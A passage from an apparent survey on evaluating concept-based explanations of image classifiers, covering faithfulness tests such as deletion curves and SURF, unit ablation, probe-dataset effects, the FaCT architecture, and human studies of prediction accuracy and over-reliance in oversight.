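A concept can be coherent and well named without affecting the network's answer. The networks that detected COVID-19 in X-rays, for example, stayed almost as accurate without the filter for greyness. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) calls an explanation completely faithful if a fixed calculation can reproduce the network's output from it for every input. No short list of concepts meets that standard. Researchers therefore measure how far an explanation falls short, or look for indirect signs of faithfulness, such as a drop in the class score when a concept disappears.

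### Rebuilding activations and repeating the extraction

The simplest check on a factorisation is its relative error, the size of the difference between the rebuilt and the original activations divided by the size of the originals. A small error can still ruin the prediction, and a large one can leave it intact. Suppose a layer has two filters, and a class gives them weights of 0 and 5:

```
                activations    relative error    class score
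original        (10, 1)              0                5
rebuilding A    (10, 0)             0.10              0
rebuilding B    ( 2, 1)             0.80              5
```

Rebuilding A loses only the small activation, but the class depends entirely on that activation. Feeding the rebuilt activations to the rest of the network, as ICE does, exposes this kind of loss.

A second check is whether the same concepts return when the images change. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from separate groups of 1,000 images, paired each concept with its counterpart in the other groups, and measured the cosine between them. They also measured how far the rebuilt activations lie from the nearest real ones, since a method may describe activations that the network never produces. On two other convolutional networks, the three extraction methods ranked in the same order for error and instability as on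 ResNet-50. Lower is better in every column:

| Method | Error, EfficientNetV2 | Error, MobileNetV2 | Instability, EfficientNetV2 | Instability, MobileNetV2 | Distance from real activations, EfficientNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 2.44 |
| NMF | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 1.98 |
| K-means | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 1.76 |

PCA is furthest from real activations, partly because it can produce negative values, which are impossible after ReLU. K-means is closest because it replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster, but this also removes most of the variety. NMF again comes second in every column. As with FastCAV's vectors, stability alone does not show that the concepts are right.

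### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test checks whether the concepts an explanation ranks highest affect the network's output most. Fel and colleagues set the amount of the top concept to zero inside the network, record the class score, then set the second concept to zero as well, and continue until none remain. If the ranking is right, the score falls steeply at first, so the area under the curve of scores is small.

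Suppose three concepts, A, B and C, contribute 5, 3 and 2 points to a score of 10. The area here is the average height of the curve when straight lines join the points:

```
concepts deleted           0     1     2     3     area
A first, then B, then C   10     5     2     0       4
C first, then B, then A   10     8     5     0       6
```

Insertion starts with every concept at zero and adds the most important first. With the correct order, the score rises from 0 to 5, 8 and 10, and the area under the curve is 6. A higher area is better. The direction of the scale can differ between papers. For example, *FACE* (2025) reports the area over the deletion curve, so a higher deletion score is better.

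Both tests check only the order of the concepts. If the correct importance scores for A, B and C were 5, 3 and 2, an explanation that gave them 100, 2 and 1 would produce the same curves but badly mislead a reader about B.

Redundant concepts cause a different problem. Take again the network that can recognise a safe by either its dial or a watermark, and suppose the score is the larger of the two signals, both of which equal 6. Deleting either concept alone leaves the score at 6, so testing them one at a time would make both look useless. Deleting one and then the other brings the score to 0, but the whole drop is then attributed to the concept deleted second.

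In the layer just before the output, the concepts' contributions add up, as in the example with A, B and C. Fel and colleagues prove that four importance measures, including integrated gradients, rank concepts in the best possible order there. The plain gradient used in TCAV is not one of the four, because it doesn't account for how much of a concept the image contains. CRAFT's Sobol indices are not among them either, and they don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score. In earlier layers of ResNet-50, where concepts interact, all the measures Fel and colleagues tried tended to be less faithful.

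### ABC against CRAFT

Bianchi and colleagues compared ABC with CRAFT using a deletion test on 5,000 ImageNet images from ten classes. They adapted the test from Fel and colleagues, deleting concepts from the image instead of from the activations. Both methods produce a heatmap for each concept, and Bianchi and colleagues set pixels to zero where the heatmap exceeded its 95th percentile, which is about 5% of the image. They removed the concepts cumulatively in one run and one at a time in the other.

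The two methods produced similar curves. In both runs, the concept ranked first lowered the class score the most, and later concepts lowered it by progressively smaller amounts. The main difference was that ABC's top concept lowered the score more than CRAFT's did. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that ABC's top concepts cover the relevant part of the image more distinctly, and they describe the two methods' fidelity as comparable.

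ABC's clear lead in the matching game shows that its concepts are easier to recognise, but the deletion test gives only slight evidence that they also match what the network computes more closely. ABC's larger first drop may have occurred because CRAFT split what ABC treats as one concept into two overlapping ones. The test also lacks a comparison with blank patches in random places, a control that proved important for VisionLogic and would have shown how much of the drop comes simply from damaging the picture.

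### Why blanking is an imperfect test

Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests too unreliable to use because nobody knows how to delete exactly one concept and because methods differ in how they fill the gap. Blanking a cat's nose also removes the whiskers and the texture of the fur, so a drop in the score could come from any of them. ACE fills the gap with grey, while MCD, a later method, paints in plausible content, which avoids an obvious hole but may introduce new evidence. If the score falls faster in one paper than in another, the difference may therefore come from the filling.

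The second reason is that the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. The network was trained on ordinary photographs, so its response to one with a blank patch may be close to arbitrary. The patch may even count as evidence for a class, for example if it resembles a switched-off screen. Deleting concepts inside the network avoids altering the image but can create combinations of activations that no real image produces.

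Both objections limit what a drop in the score can prove, but the drop is still some evidence. If two methods blank equally large areas in the same way, as ABC and CRAFT did, much of the distortion should affect both. Someone who wants to hide what a model relies on can also manipulate its explanations.

### Tests with a known answer

Kumar and Ahuja try to calculate the network's output from the explanation instead of deleting anything. For each class, their measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance and adds up the results. A reader has to do roughly the same calculation mentally to get from a list of concepts to a prediction. SURF then converts the totals into probabilities and takes half the sum of their absolute differences from the network's probabilities. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and those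 calculated from the explanation are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.2.

They also tested the measures themselves. The best explanation of a network's last layer is the layer's own weights, so these served as a perfect explanation. Kumar and Ahuja then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and finally the concepts too. A sound measure should report no error for the first explanation and large errors for the random ones. They compared SURF with ICE's approach and with that of ConceptSHAP, which trains a small extra network to rebuild the activations. These are the errors in the probabilities for a ResNet-50:

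| Explanation | SURF | ICE's approach | ConceptSHAP's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Random importance scores | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Random concepts and scores | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

ICE's measure does not use the importance scores, so it cannot detect errors in them. ConceptSHAP's measure gave the completely random explanation the best score, probably because its extra network has a million learned parameters and can learn to produce the answer from random directions. A misleading explanation could therefore score well on either measure.

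Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to existing methods, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, at 0.20. ICE had an error of 0.63, and CRAFT had 0.88, which was no better than random concepts. They conclude that none of the seven methods they tested is faithful. Extracting more concepts barely helped ICE and CRAFT, and on some measures made them worse.

This verdict is harsh on CRAFT, because SURF applies the concepts of every class to every image, whereas CRAFT extracts concepts from images of one class to explain that class. CRAFT's Sobol indices are also shares of variation and were not designed as multipliers. Even so, the class with the highest SURF total matched the network's answer for 90.6% of images. The result does show that a reader cannot work out the network's probabilities from CRAFT's concepts and scores. SURF works only on the last layer.

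Other recent benchmarks use labels as their known answers. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the weights that connect concepts to bird species with labels of the species' actual attributes. *MAxBench* (2026) uses activations labeled with concepts to score how completely and how exclusively a method recovers each concept. But a network may not use the attributes or concepts that are labeled. If it identifies a bird by the branch it sits on, a faithful explanation will not match the labels, and an explanation that lists the correct plumage will score better despite being wrong about the network. The planted captions and tags that Kim and colleagues and *Visual-TCAV* used better show what the network uses, because the researchers controlled what it could learn.

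*ConceptSMILE* (2026) checks stability and consistency without labels. It tests stability by adding irrelevant marks to an image and checking whether the explanation changes, and consistency by repeating the analysis on the same image and checking whether the result is the same. It measures "faithfulness" as the correlation between how strongly it disturbs the evidence for a concept and how much the response to that concept changes. This tests whether the concept score depends on the image, but not whether the class score depends on the concept.

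### Switching off units

Freiesleben's second condition for representing a concept, that removing the unit must remove the concept's role in the prediction, calls for experiments inside the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set one feature map at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error grew. They wanted to know whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others, and measured this selectivity as follows:

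```
selectivity = (m_top − m_rest) / (m_top + m_rest)
```

Here m_top is the unit's average activation for its strongest class, and m_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for churches and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 4/8, or 0.5.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In an 11-layer network trained on small images, removing selective maps tended to do less damage, with a correlation of −0.43 between selectivity and damage. This relationship came mostly from the early layers and was absent in the later ones. Some units mattered more than others, but selectivity was a poor predictor of a unit's importance.

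This is a reason not to assume that a unit with a clear meaning must be important. It is not conclusive for concepts, because Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes. A wheel detector responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so it would get a low score even though its meaning is clear. They acknowledge that their results may not carry over to such units. Averaging over all classes also hides damage confined to a few of them. If removing a unit made a network fail on every image of one class out of 1,000, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

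A 2018 follow-up to Network Dissection by the same team therefore looked at single classes. According to Freiesleben, removing units had little effect on overall performance and lowered performance on individual classes by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben finds this unconvincing as evidence that units represent concepts, and expects that removing all 37 units that match "airplane" in one ResNet would barely affect how well it recognises airplanes.

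That last claim is a prediction, and it needs testing more than the others. If 37 units share a function, removing one should do little harm, so we would have to remove them together to find out whether the function depends on them. Meynen and colleagues removed sets of filters from VGG-16 and found that groups of filters can matter. An overseer can't tell from a unit's name whether it belongs to such a group.

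The size of the damage also depends on what replaces the unit's output. Morcos and colleagues found that setting feature maps to their average activation harmed a network more than setting them to zero.

### Different images, different explanations

Switching a unit off tests its role, but the unit's name still depends on the images used to choose the name. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to name 123 units of a scene classifier twice, first with photographs from ADE20k and then with photographs from Pascal. For 60 units, the two names were very different. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k (score 0.07) and "horse" with Pascal (score 0.17). Other units received related names, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

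Units that respond to several things could explain part of this. But the name from one collection usually scored below the cut-off of 0.04 in the other, so most of these units did not simply qualify for both names. The method probably contributes too, because it sets each unit's threshold from the probe images, so a new collection changes which responses count as strong.

Explanations of whole classes also changed with the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts the classifier's outputs from the concepts labelled in each image. For hockey arenas, the top concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. An overseer who saw only the Pascal list might conclude that the network was badly flawed, when the fault could lie in the probe dataset.

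Their other objection, that the concepts may be harder for networks to learn than the classes, also applies to many classes besides bathrooms. They measured how well a simple classifier could detect each Broden concept from a network's features, using a score that corrects for how common the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts such as markings and 65.9% for species. Each of the ten scene classes they examined closely had at least one concept among its top five that was harder to detect than the class itself. For example, "art gallery" scored 27.4%, while "sculpture", one of its top five concepts, scored 0.7%.

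The comparison favours the classes, because the classifier was trained to recognise them, while the concept detectors used features learned for another task. Using features from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference, but that network was not trained to recognise sculptures either. Still, a network that can barely detect sculptures is unlikely to rely on them. "Sculpture" may appear in the explanation only because sculptures and art galleries occur together. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat learnability as a minimum requirement. A concept that fails it is suspect, but passing does not show that the concept plays a part in the decision.

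### When pictures of a unit mislead

Developers sometimes generate an image that strongly activates the unit instead of using a probe dataset. This technique, activation maximisation, starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the unit's activation. The resulting image seems to depend only on the network, since nobody has to choose photographs.

Freiesleben describes a case in which three runs on the same unit, with slightly different starting points and objectives, produced images that look like cat heads, car fronts and the bodies of bees. Someone who saw only the cat image would call the unit a cat detector. The researchers who generated the images concluded that the unit responds to several things. That may be right, but Freiesleben asks how anyone can be sure from such unrepresentative examples. The images are also so strange that viewers can see what they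 expect in them, and textures the network uses may mean nothing to a person.

Photographs of cats, cars and bees would show whether the unit responds to all three, but neither they nor the generated images can show whether it affects the prediction. Morcos and colleagues raise the same concern, since a unit can have a striking optimal image even when removing the unit makes no difference.

### Building traceable concepts into the network

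All these tests are necessary because a post hoc method describes a network that never uses the method's concepts. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) propose changing the network so that it does use them. They insert a sparse autoencoder between two layers and pass on only the activations it reconstructs, so the prediction has to go through the concepts. The other layers are of a special type called B-cos, which makes it possible to divide the class score exactly among the concepts.

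In the simplest case, a B-cos unit has a weight vector w of length 1. It multiplies the ordinary weighted sum of its inputs x by the cosine between the two vectors:

```
output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|

w = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)      x = (4, 2, 2, 1)
w · x = 4.5                   cos = 4.5 / 5 = 0.9
output = 4.5 × 0.9 = 4.05
contributions: 1.8 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.45 = 4.05
```

For this input, the unit acts like a weighted sum with weights of 0.45, so each input value's contribution can be calculated exactly. The same holds for a stack of such layers. In one photograph of a school bus, for example, a concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the class score. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues can trace the concept back to individual pixels in the same way.

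Even when a concept's contribution is exact, removing the concept can change the output by a different amount, because the weights depend on the input. If the first input in the example became 0, the cosine would fall to 0.83 and the output would fall by 1.97 to 2.08, although the input's contribution was 1.8.

The contributions do rank concepts well. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution, the class score fell more steeply than when they ordered them by plain gradients or Sobol indices, especially in earlier layers. Part of the early drop came from a few concepts that are active in every image, but the advantage remained when the researchers left those concepts in place. The comparison with Sobol indices is less fair because, with thousands of concepts, the researchers had to estimate the indices from far fewer samples than CRAFT uses.

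On ImageNet, the models lost less than 3% in accuracy compared with the same B-cos networks without the autoencoder, and they took less than 0.2 milliseconds longer to process an image. The larger drawback is that a developer has to adopt the special architecture and train an autoencoder for it. A hospital that already uses an ordinary convolutional network would have to replace it.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also acknowledge that faithful concepts need not be understandable, and people in their study gave some of them low ratings. The set of concepts is also not unique. Autoencoders trained on the same layer with different sparsity settings produced dictionaries with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.76, where 1 means identical. Two versions of FaCT built on one network could therefore each divide their scores exactly among concepts and still list partly different concepts for the same photograph.

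## Testing whether people can use the explanations

A concept can be faithful to the network without helping people judge the network's answers. To test whether it helps, researchers ask participants to rate an explanation, recognise the concept in it, predict what the network will do, or tell the network's correct answers from its wrong ones.

Only prediction and error-catching directly test whether an explanation helps with oversight, because an overseer has to anticipate where the system will fail and reject its answer when it does. An explanation can do well on the other two tasks without any connection to the network. For example, a program could ignore the network and put five clear photographs of wheels next to every picture the network classifies as "car". People would recognise the wheels and might well rate the explanation highly, but they would learn nothing about why the network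 sometimes mistakes a bus for a car. The survey of Interpretable Network Visualizations only collected ratings, and ABC's matching game only tested recognition, so we don't know whether either method would help someone supervise VGG-16.

### Rating an explanation

Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to rate an AI that judged whether scenes with people near railway tracks were dangerous. For every scene, participants first said whether the AI's decision was right. They then saw a heatmap and five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had seen, and rated its performance from 0 to 100. There was no real AI. Müller assembled the snippets by hand to control how they differed from the scene. For a person walking on the tracks, the five versions were as follows, with the average ratings over all scenes:

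| Version | What the snippets show | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | people walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | people doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | people standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | people walking, on the tracks or elsewhere | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | people in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Participants rated the generalising snippets below the precise ones and no better than snippets that consistently showed the wrong action. Müller had expected people to welcome the generalising snippets as a sign that the AI had learned what makes a situation dangerous, since danger depends more on where the person is than on what they are doing. When participants mentioned variety among the snippets, they nearly always criticised it. A developer who keeps only the concepts that people find most coherent may therefore discard signs that a network generalises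 well.

Participants noticed mistakes about the tracks even when the decision was correct. When they agreed with the AI that a scene was dangerous, they gave the AI 91 points if the snippets were precise, 66 if the snippets got the relation to the tracks wrong, and 44 if the snippets were irrelevant. Overseers need to notice such mistakes, because a system that is right for the wrong reason will probably fail on other scenes. But participants judged the decision before they saw any snippets, so the experiment cannot show whether concepts help people notice a wrong decision.

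### Recognising a concept

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) tested whether 58 people could recognize extracted concepts. In their method, a language model lists attributes typical of a class, such as "yellow beak". A segmentation model outlines these attributes in photographs, and the program computes a concept vector from the average activations of the outlined regions. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates, much as in Zhang and colleagues' study of ICE. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD, compared with 20% for guessing.

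ConEx had an advantage here because its concepts start as words for visible parts of an object, and a yellow beak is probably easier to recognise than a cluster of image segments. Each participant also saw only 15 examples, divided among the three methods. Elisha and colleagues take their results as evidence that faithful explanations are also easier to understand. However, they measured faithfulness in separate tests without people, and they didn't ask participants to predict what the network would do.

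### Predicting how a unit responds

Some of the earliest prediction tests concerned single units. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues compared photographs that strongly activate a unit with synthetic images made by activation maximisation. Participants studied one kind of image and then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly. They were right 82% of the time after studying synthetic images and 92% after studying photographs, compared with 50% by guessing. They were also faster and more confident after studying photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline.

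These scores probably overstate how well people understood the units. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) points out that each choice was between a photograph with an extremely high activation and one with an extremely low activation. Most images an overseer sees would fall in between.

A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), made the task harder by requiring participants to work out which part of a photograph a unit depended on. They saw two copies of the photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy that would still activate the unit strongly. The experiment had more than 12,000 trials with 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. According to *Don't trust your eyes*, synthetic images were again less helpful than photographs. This favours methods such as CRAFT and ABC, which illustrate concepts with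 pieces of real images. However, someone who knows what a unit responds to may not know what the whole network will output.

### Predicting what the network will answer

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people to predict whether a VGG-16 network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples, half correctly recognised and half errors. Some participants also saw heatmaps for the examples, computed with LRP. Participants with heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was only just statistically significant, even though everyone earned a bonus for each correct answer. The heatmaps drew attention to particular features, but knowing these features did little to help people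 predict the network's output for a new image.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) turned prediction into a general measure in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* and tested it on 1,150 people. Participants saw five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, an explanation of each answer. They then predicted the answers for seven new images without any explanation. Each person did this three times. Withholding the explanations during the test matters because a heatmap can reveal the answer even to someone who hasn't learned how the network works.

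The Utility score is, in effect, people's average accuracy after training with explanations, divided by the accuracy of a group trained without them. In a task where the network told huskies from wolves partly by their background, the group trained with Grad-CAM scored 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% in the three sessions. The group without explanations scored 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%:

```
Utility = (77.6 + 85.7 + 84.1) / (55.7 + 66.2 + 62.9) = 1.34
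```

A control group that saw heatmaps unrelated to the network had a Utility of 0.95, so the gain from Grad-CAM did not come merely from having something extra to look at.

In a second task, telling apart two families of leaves, the best heatmaps had a Utility of 1.13. The third task, which is closest to oversight, used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the network had misclassified. None of the six heatmap methods helped people predict the network's answers, and the best had a Utility of 1.00.

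The usual tests of faithfulness also did not predict which heatmaps would help people. Methods that did well on deletion tests were, if anything, slightly less useful. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps did not help with the foxes because they show which parts of an image influence the network but not what it detects there.

If this is right, concepts should help where heatmaps fail. Geng and colleagues tested this when they revised VisionLogic, using the same design with 465 people. These are the average accuracies over the three sessions:

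| Task | No explanation | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 68% | 69% | 61% | 85% |
| Otter or beaver | 89% | 86% | 89% | 98% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 86% | 80% | 78% | 84% |

VisionLogic clearly helped people find the bias in the husky task, where its Utility was 1.25. In the otter and beaver task its Utility was 1.10, and Geng and colleagues report that it did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT but not significantly better than no explanation. In the fox task, people did best without any explanation, although VisionLogic came close with a Utility of 0.98. ACE and CRAFT did not help much in any of the tasks.

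This counts against the idea that concepts solve the problem with heatmaps, but it is not a complete test. People without explanations already predicted 86% of the answers in the fox task, compared with 60% in Colin and colleagues' version, so explanations had less room to improve their predictions. Geng and colleagues also presented all three methods as boxes drawn on the images, to make the comparison fair. Like a heatmap, a box around a fox's ears shows a place and leaves the viewer to guess the property. The groups were also fairly small, with 18 to 45 people each.

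Colin and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that used synthetic images, so the researchers knew which features biased the network. Neither concepts nor altered versions of the images helped people find those features. CRP did better in its test with black borders, but the participants in that test knew which flaw to look for.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people directly whether a network was right. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each and tested four kinds of explanation, mostly for networks that identify bird species. The four were Grad-CAM; BagNet, which builds its heatmaps from small regions of the image; ProtoPNet, which matches parts of the image to patches from the training photographs; and ProtoTree, which arranges such matches in a decision tree. The last three are networks designed to be interpretable,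 and none of the four extracts concepts from a trained network.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. They believed most of the wrong predictions:

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
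| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

The distinction task made it harder to simply agree. Participants saw explanations for four possible species, without their names, and had to pick the correct species. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. When asked instead which species the network had chosen, they were right in 53.6% of the cases where the network was wrong.

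So people learned more from the heatmaps about the network's choice than about the correct answer. We should expect this when the network is wrong, because a faithful explanation shows the evidence that misled it. People who can't tell the species apart have no grounds for rejecting that evidence, so they would need some knowledge of birds as well as the heatmap to catch the error.

Critics have mostly objected to how HIVE compares methods. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that people give unreliable answers when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It adds that HIVE hid the activation values that prototype networks use to reach their decisions. Colin and colleagues object that HIVE simplified the more complex explanations, which makes them look easier to use than they are. For instance, ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes and takes up to ten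 steps to classify an image, but participants judged only the last two.

HIVE had no group without explanations, because the species' names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to base its answers on. The agreement task therefore shows that people believed wrong predictions that came with explanations, but not that the explanations were the reason.

### Measuring over-reliance

People over-rely on an AI when they accept its wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. Asking them how much they trust the system does not measure either, since someone can say they trust a system a lot and still check every answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured what people did. In 20 of them, participants answered on their own before they saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer.

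Suppose a radiologist looks at 100 scans, decides whether each one shows bleeding, sees the AI's answer, and decides again:

| First answer | AI's answer | Scans | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 60 | 60 |
| wrong | right | 20 | 15 |
| right | wrong | 12 | 6 |
| wrong | wrong | 8 | 0 |

The radiologist's accuracy rises from 72% to 81%, which looks like a success. But of the 20 scans the AI got wrong, the radiologist ends up with the AI's answer on 14, an over-reliance rate of 70%. That figure has a weakness of its own, because on eight of those scans the radiologist had already made the same mistake alone. Two newer measures count only the scans on which the two disagreed at first:

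```
relative AI reliance    =  wrong answers corrected after right advice
                           / wrong first answers that met right advice
                        =  15 / 20  =  0.75

relative self-reliance  =  right answers kept despite wrong advice
                           / right first answers that met wrong advice
                        =  6 / 12   =  0.50
```

Relative self-reliance is the more important of the two for oversight. Here, when the AI contradicted a correct answer, the radiologist gave it up half the time, and the rise in accuracy doesn't show this.

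The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed give little reason to expect that explanations alone will fix the problem. Explanations based on examples or input features had no clear effect on appropriate reliance. Making people think harder before they accepted the advice and offering a second opinion both helped. Other information on the screen can also affect reliance. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) describe an experiment on loan applications in which people relied more on the AI when it reported high confidence.

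### Concepts that people can correct

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) compared people who saw concepts with people who saw only the AI's answer. A concept bottleneck model detects concepts from a fixed list, such as "striped chest", and then calculates its answer from those concepts alone. Developers choose the concepts and train the model to detect them, rather than extracting them from a finished network.

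The design lets users correct the model's concepts and see how the prediction changes. If the model has missed a striped chest, for example, the user can switch that concept on. ABC's explanations are post hoc, so correcting the concepts it lists for an ordinary network such as VGG-16 would change the explanation but not the prediction.

Bogani and colleagues ran one study with 363 people, who sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones, and another with 342 people, who sorted photographs into two species of sparrow. Each model used six concepts. Everyone judged ten items, and in the groups with AI support, the model was wrong about two of them. These are the shares of items people got right:

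| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| AI's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users could correct | 83% | 83% |

Showing people concepts along with the model's answer helped little more than showing the answer alone, and none of the differences between the three groups with AI support was significant. The clearest benefit was on emails the model got wrong, where people who saw concepts they could not change judged 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. This is fairly direct evidence that concepts can reduce over-reliance on the model, although it comes from text rather than images.

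With the birds, the benefit depended on using the concepts. About a third of the people who could correct them never did. Leaving those people out raises the group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, which is significantly better than with the answer alone. It also raises accuracy on the model's errors from 60% to 65%, though that comparison is with the whole group, not with people who saw only the answer. The active users may have been more motivated from the start. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains everything, because leaving out the inactive users made no such difference with the emails.

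Active users resisted more of the model's errors, but they may still have been influenced by them. People without AI support got 73% of all the birds right and 74% of those the model classified correctly, which implies roughly 69% where the model was wrong. Even the active users did no better than people working alone on the birds the model got wrong. These differences are small and were not significant, but they suggest that the concepts reduced the harm from wrong advice without removing it.

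In the bird study, people changed 33% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly and only 5% of the others. They were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed something, compared with 79% of the rest. With the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the others, but this did not improve their accuracy. Bogani and colleagues think the difference arises because anyone can see whether a bird has a striped chest, whereas it is a matter of opinion whether an email creates "time pressure". They had also picked photographs in which all six features were visible. Concepts extracted from filters are often unnamed groups of patches, which would be harder to check against an image.

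Correcting concepts also made people slightly more sceptical. Compared with people who saw only the answer, active users in both studies agreed less that the system could outperform a human novice. Some scepticism was justified, because the model was wrong about one item in five. Bogani and colleagues treat lower trust as a possible drawback, but an overseer who trusts such a system less may supervise it better.

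### How many concepts people will accept

Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to avoid overloading people, citing work by Ramaswamy and colleagues that suggests people may find models with many concepts impractical. Researchers testing other kinds of explanation have found similar limits. When the HIVE team piloted ProtoTree, its full decision process overwhelmed participants. Alqaraawi and colleagues noticed in their pilots that people who saw too many example images tended to look at only some of them, so the researchers settled on 12.

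Researchers chose these numbers when designing their experiments and did not measure a limit. The right number surely depends on the task and the time available. Still, six is far below the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder, and even ABC's 4 to 12 concepts per class may be too many for someone who has a few seconds per image. A practical tool would have to show only a selection, which again raises the problem of what it leaves out.

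People seem to want some explanation. Participants in HIVE said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. This preference is a little worrying because the same participants often believed wrong predictions. They also rated their own understanding slightly lower after learning how they had done.

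### Studies with professionals

Participants in most of these experiments had no expertise in the task. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people, and seven simulated the AI. Professionals may use explanations differently. Müller notes that train drivers pay attention to a person's actions and body language when judging danger, while the novices in the railway experiment cared little about actions. Drivers might therefore object to a concept that gets the action wrong, or appreciate one that generalises.

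Even experts can rely too much on a system. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study of a system that helped primary care physicians diagnose balance disorders. Physicians who received fuller explanations came to rely on it too much, even though they knew it could be wrong.

There is very little evidence on whether dermatologists or radiologists would catch more of an existing network's errors after seeing concepts extracted from its filters. Bogani and colleagues name only two earlier studies that measured how well people performed with concept explanations. One of them, by Furby and colleagues (2025), included people with expertise in dermatology, who classified images with the help of a concept bottleneck model. It cannot show whether the concepts helped, because it had no group without AI support and no group that saw only the model's answer. Its concepts were also built into the model,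 not extracted from its filters. A useful experiment would have dermatologists or radiologists diagnose real cases before and after seeing the network's answer, with and without the concepts, and include enough wrong answers to measure how many they reject.

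## How concept explanations are argued to support human oversight

Few experiments have tested concept explanations on professionals, so the case for using them in oversight rests mainly on an argument. The argument is that an explanation can prevent harm if it is faithful to the network and the overseer understands it, sees from it that something is wrong, has the power and time to act, and acts well. If any of these conditions is not met, the explanation prevents no harm.

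### What each link needs

Suppose a tool that flags bleeding in head CT scans makes 100 errors and gives a concept explanation with each. In 80 cases, the explanation reflects what the network computed. The radiologist understands 60 of those, sees a sign that something is wrong in 30, has the time and authority to act on 24, and makes the right correction in 20. Each step succeeds at least half the time, but together they lead to a correction for only a fifth of the errors. The radiologist would have caught some of those 20 from the scan alone, and will sometimes reject a correct answer because its explanation looks odd. The benefit is therefore the number of errors caught because of the explanations, minus the number the explanations cause.

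An explanation has to be faithful for the scan in question, not just on average. Errors are more likely on unusual images, and concepts extracted from typical images may describe unusual ones badly. It would help to display how much of the score the concepts leave unexplained, which can be calculated with ICE.

Understanding takes more than clear names. A radiologist who reads "bright region, 60%" as a 60% chance of bleeding has misunderstood a correct explanation.

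The third link holds only if the error is visible in the concepts. Calcium deposits and fresh blood both look bright on a CT scan, and Gaube and colleagues list calcifications among the things that can confuse such a tool. If the network mistakes calcium for blood, the concept "bright region" will be faithful and easy to understand, but it will not reveal the mistake. The concept "movement streak" would reveal an error, because a streak caused by a patient moving is not evidence of bleeding.

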